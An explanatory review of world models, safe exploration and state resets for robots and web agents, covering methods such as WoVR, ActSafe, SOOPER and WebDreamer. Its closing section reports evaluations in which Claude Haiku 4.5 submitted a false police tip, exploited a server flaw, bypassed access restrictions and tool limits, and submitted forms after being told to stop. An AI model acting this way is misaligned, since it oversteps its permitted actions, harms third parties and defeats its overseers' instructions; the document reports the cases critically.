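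A policy can exploit such errors just as it can exploit a mistake in a simulator's physics. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from, but that a weaker form is avoidable if the agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead. On a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing upright, the rewards predicted by *Dream-MPC* (2026) were close to the actual ones, probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

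### Practising near past failures

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used short predictions to make a world model more useful for training robots. The model generates video of what the robot's cameras would show. In one example, the video showed a successful grasp when the real robot had failed, and a policy trained on that video would have learned to repeat the mistake.

WoVR therefore starts some imagined attempts from saved moments in real ones, especially moments just before a failure. As with state restore, the arm can practise the difficult part of a task directly, and the model doesn't first have to predict everything that led up to it. After this imagined practice, the improved policy makes some new real attempts, which the program uses to correct the model.

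In a set of simulated tasks, a vision-language-action model that had seen one demonstration per task succeeded 40.5% of the time. With 2,500 attempts in the environment for each group of ten tasks, direct practice raised this to 44.6%, while WoVR reached 69.5%.

On physical robots, WoVR raised the average success rate from 51.1% to 80.0% for a Franka arm, and from 15.5% to 28.9% for a less precise AgileX Piper arm. An earlier method that treated its world model as an ordinary simulator reached 64.5% on the Franka and 18.9% on the Piper. One Piper task was folding a towel, which OmniReset's rigid objects could not represent. Success on that task rose only from 3 to 6 out of 30 attempts.

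The quality of the world model makes a large difference. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared two world models on four real tasks, using the same starting policy and the same amount of practice. With one model, the policy did not improve or got worse on two tasks. With the other, WorldSync, it improved on all four, and the final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher. Each rate comes from 25 attempts, so the difference is three to six successes per task.

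In both studies the robots could already do part of each task, so they were refining skills more than exploring. A model can also predict what happens near past failures more easily than what happens in places the robot has never been.

### Being curious and cautious at once

One response to unreliable predictions is to keep the robot away from anything unfamiliar. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat high uncertainty in the world model as a sign of a possible hazard. Their filter replaces a risky action with a safer one, and they tested it on a real Franka arm. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead checks each prediction against what the robot then observes, and uses the errors to set the level of pessimism. Both approaches can protect a robot doing a known job, but a filter that blocks everything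 unfamiliar would also stop it from exploring.

ActSafe separates uncertainty about what will happen from uncertainty about whether it is safe. It keeps a set of world models that all fit the data so far, and it looks for the policy with the most uncertain results, provided that

max over f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

where J_c(π, f) is the expected damage if policy π runs in model f, and d is the permitted amount. Suppose five models predict damage of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 for a certain push, and the limit is 0.5. The average is 0.32, which looks acceptable, but ActSafe rejects the push because one plausible model predicts 0.9. If all five predict little damage but disagree about where the cup will end up, the arm can try it.

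In simulated pendulum and pole-balancing tasks, ActSafe caused no damage while it explored, whereas a version that used only the average prediction broke the safety limit. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues first gave ActSafe 200,000 steps of practice in which damage did not count, which would take more than five and a half hours at ten actions a second. It then broke the limits much less often than the methods they compared it with, but still broke them sometimes. The image-based version also uses the type of world model in which Berger and colleagues found misleading agreement, so it may underestimate some dangers.

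Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a policy that is already safe but not very good. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the robot explore only while

damage so far + predicted further damage < d

The prediction is deliberately pessimistic and assumes that the safe policy will take over after the next action. If the limit is 1 and the robot has already used 0.3, it may take an action predicted to add 0.5, but if the action is predicted to add 0.8, the safe policy takes over at once. This resembles the early aborts in *Leave no Trace*, but SOOPER's backup policy has to be safe from the beginning, while the earlier one had to learn from failures.

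Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small, fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The safe policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car learned to earn roughly twice as much reward as the safe policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. This experiment required less of the simulator than OmniReset does, because the simulator only had to produce a cautious policy for the car to improve on.

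Vignola and colleagues used a similar car but started from recordings of real drives. Their algorithm requires each policy to be safe in every one of several sampled models. A version that checked only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions. They also prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy, but only among those it can reach by gradually changing a safe policy while keeping it safe at every step.

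All three algorithms need some knowledge of what is safe before they start, and all learn in episodes. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that theirs effectively requires manual resets, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning from a single run to future work. The safety limits also apply only to average damage across attempts. With a limit of 0.01 broken cups per attempt, an arm could break about ten cups in 1,000 attempts and stay within the limit.

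## Do software agents have resets?

Many current agents are language models that use a computer by writing commands, clicking links and filling in forms. If such an agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment containing everything it can affect, a program can save and restore that environment exactly, as an emulator does with an Atari game. But many jobs people want done involve somebody else's computer. Restoring the agent's own computer doesn't undo a sent email, a payment or a form filed on a live website.

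### What a machine snapshot undoes

The broadest way to restore state in software is to load a snapshot of a whole machine. A *virtual machine* is a computer that runs as a program on another computer, so the host can copy its memory, disk and running programs to a file. Loading the file brings back every open window and half-typed sentence. Loading it on five hosts gives five agents the same starting point, much as GowU clones one promising game for a whole group of players.

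The snapshot covers only what is inside the machine.

| Action | What restoring brings back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file in the sandbox | The file | Nothing |
| Ordering from a copy of a shop inside the sandbox | The shop's records from before the order | Nothing |
| Ordering from a real shop | The agent's browser from before the order | The order and the charge |
| Sending an email to someone outside | The unsent draft | The message in the recipient's inbox |

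Restoring a snapshot can even make things worse. Suppose an agent pays a £40 bill and then makes a mistake, so the program loads a snapshot from before the payment. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it pays again. Five copies started from that snapshot, all with access to the same bank account, might each pay the bill unless the bank recognised the duplicates.

An agent can undo some outside actions. It can cancel an order or ask for a refund, which is the software version of a reset policy, but this works only while the shop allows it.

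### Go-Explore with a language model

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) adapts Go-Explore to tasks in which a language model does the exploring. The original program chose saved states by formula, acted at random and kept new states according to fixed rules. Intelligent Go-Explore uses GPT-4 for all three decisions. From a numbered list of saved states, GPT-4 selects the one it rates most promising, and the program loads that state. GPT-4 then picks a few actions, given a list of those it has already tried from there, and selects which of the new states are interesting enough to keep.

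This is meant for environments where nobody could write the rules in advance. A state may be a paragraph describing a pantry with flour on the shelf, and whether the flour matters depends on the task.

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 problems within 150 operations and was 70.8% faster on average than depth-first search, which follows each line of calculation to its end before trying another. In BabyAI, a small grid world, it had 250 steps per task, while an earlier method trained by reinforcement learning had used 1.5 million. In a text game about finding a coin in a maze of rooms, it was the only method tested that succeeded.

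Lu and colleagues also replaced the model's decisions one at a time. The table shows success rates over 100 problems in the first column and 25 attempts in each of the others.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, putting one object beside another | Text game, cooking a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of saved state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state kept | 93% | 64% | 64% |
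| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Original Go-Explore, using visit counts | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Of the three changes, using random actions hurt performance the most. In GowU's results on Montezuma's Revenge, random actions worked as well as learned ones, and the choice of saved state mattered most. A random movement can take a game character somewhere new, but a random command is unlikely to be the next step of a recipe.

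All the versions in the table return to a state by loading it in the simulator, so the comparison doesn't measure how much restoring contributes. Lu and colleagues suggest that a trained policy could return to the state instead, or that the model could follow a record of its earlier route. On a live website, the second method would mean repeating every action on the route, including any payment.

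### Searching through copies of websites

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) gave web agents a way to go back after a wrong step. They used the benchmarks WebArena and VisualWebArena, which together contain 1,722 tasks on working copies of shops, forums and other sites. The researchers host these copies themselves, so nobody is charged for an order placed there.

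The program keeps a list of pages to explore, ranked by score. It takes the highest-ranked page, asks GPT-4o how close the agent is to finishing the task, and has the agent propose up to five actions from there. Each score is the average of 20 judgements, worth 1 for a finished task, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 for failure. After examining at most 20 pages, the agent goes to the best one it has found and continues from there.

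With this search, the success rate rose from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. On a sample of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent solved 24.5% without search, 32.0% when it could examine 5 pages at a time and 37.0% when it could examine 20. It solved 43.5% when the benchmark's own test of success replaced GPT-4o's judgements. Some of the remaining failures therefore came from misjudging pages the agent had already reached, which being able to return to those pages doesn't fix.

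To backtrack, the program resets the website and repeats the actions that led to the earlier page. Koh and colleagues avoided the browser's back button because it can lose text the agent has typed or its position on the page. Replaying the actions works because the copied sites respond the same way each time, but it is slow. Returning five times to a page three actions deep, to try a different link each time, takes 5 resets and 20 actions, only 5 of which are new.

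A real shop has no such reset, and repeating the actions could place the same order twice. Koh and colleagues write that an agent on real sites would have to avoid actions it cannot undo. They suggest training a classifier to recognise such actions, or writing rules that put certain pages off limits. They also point to programming and spreadsheets, where a program can usually undo or reset what the agent has done.

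Later systems search more effectively. *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) combines a tree of possible routes with a memory of past actions. *WebOperator* (2025) considers the type of action and adds what it calls safe backtracking. With GPT-4o, *WebOperator* solved 54.6% of the WebArena tasks on a budget of 20 search steps and 42.7% on a budget of 10. It reports 35.8% for *Branch-and-Browse* with the same model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages don't show what current agents can do. They also come from copied websites, where failing to backtrack safely does no lasting harm.

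### Predicting the result of a click

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, started from the problem that Koh and colleagues had left open. They note that many actions on a single site such as Amazon are hard or impossible to undo, including placing an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings. An agent that searches by trying things may take one of these actions before it discovers that it is on the wrong branch. Search also keeps the user waiting. Their agent, WebDreamer, therefore simulates the outcomes of its options before acting.

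At each step, a language model lists possible actions, drops the irrelevant ones and writes a short description of how each remaining action would change the page. GPT-4o scores these descriptions on the same scale of 1, 0.5 and 0 that Koh and colleagues used. The agent takes the action with the highest average score, then repeats the process from the real page that results. In one example, an agent looking for a disk in an online shop considers clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a text box. It clicks "Electronics", which has the highest score, 0.8.

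This resembles a robot practising in a world model, except that WebDreamer uses the predictions to choose its next action instead of training a policy on them. It can also start without special training, because the language model's training data already included a lot of text about websites.

| Success rate with GPT-4o | Copied sites (VisualWebArena) | Live sites (Online-Mind2Web) | Live sites (Mind2Web-Live) |
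|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without planning | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search | 26.2% | Not possible | Not possible |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |

Gu and colleagues report no results for tree search on live sites because they could not reset the sites. On copied sites, tree search did slightly better than WebDreamer but took four to five times as long. A task on the copied classified-advertising site took 749 seconds with tree search, 184 with WebDreamer and 68 without planning.

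Much of the benefit came from predicting what each action would do. When the scoring model rated the actions without descriptions of their predicted effects, the agent did only slightly better than it did without planning.

Predicting more than one step ahead made the results worse, although they were still better than with no planning. The model tended to propose convenient next actions that the predicted page did not offer. Soon every route seemed to lead towards the goal, and the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones. WebDreamer therefore predicts only one step ahead. It can predict that a button will place an order, but not that a harmless-looking form will lead to a commitment three pages later.

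The scoring also measures only progress towards the task, not whether the agent could undo the action. Clicking a button that finishes the task but also shares the user's address might still score 1. The success rates don't show how often a prediction stopped the agent from doing something harmful, so the case for WebDreamer as a safety measure rests mostly on its design.

Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Dreamer-7B, to make the predictions. It came close to GPT-4o on the live sites, with 35.0% and 24.0%. But a model that predicts the results of web actions still has to learn from actions that were actually taken. To collect 3.1 million examples for Dreamer-7B, a program visited pages from a public index of the web, then clicked, typed and chose options partly at random. The researchers later filtered potentially harmful examples out of the training data, but this could not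 undo anything the program had already submitted.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

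The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. But the tip was still in the site's records in October, when Anthropic notified the police, 81 days after Claude had submitted it. Restoring the machine Claude was running on would not have changed those records.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorts the behaviour into four categories:

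- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. A spam marking that was not part of Anthropic's test kept the false tip from the police, so the small impact in that case was partly due to luck.

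None of these agents was driven by a curiosity reward, so the cases show what happens when an agent acts where nobody can undo the result, not the effects of seeking novelty. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune describes a separate case in which Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway.

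Better prediction might not have prevented that. An agent can correctly predict that a button will submit a form and still press it, if it gives more weight to finishing the task than to the instruction to stop. WebDreamer would have the same weakness, because its scoring rewards only progress. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites even if the new training fails, but it makes the tests less realistic. Gu and colleagues consider live sites a more accurate test of web agents than copies. A copy of the police website could still show whether Claude submits the form, if Claude behaves the same way there, without sending the tip to a detective.
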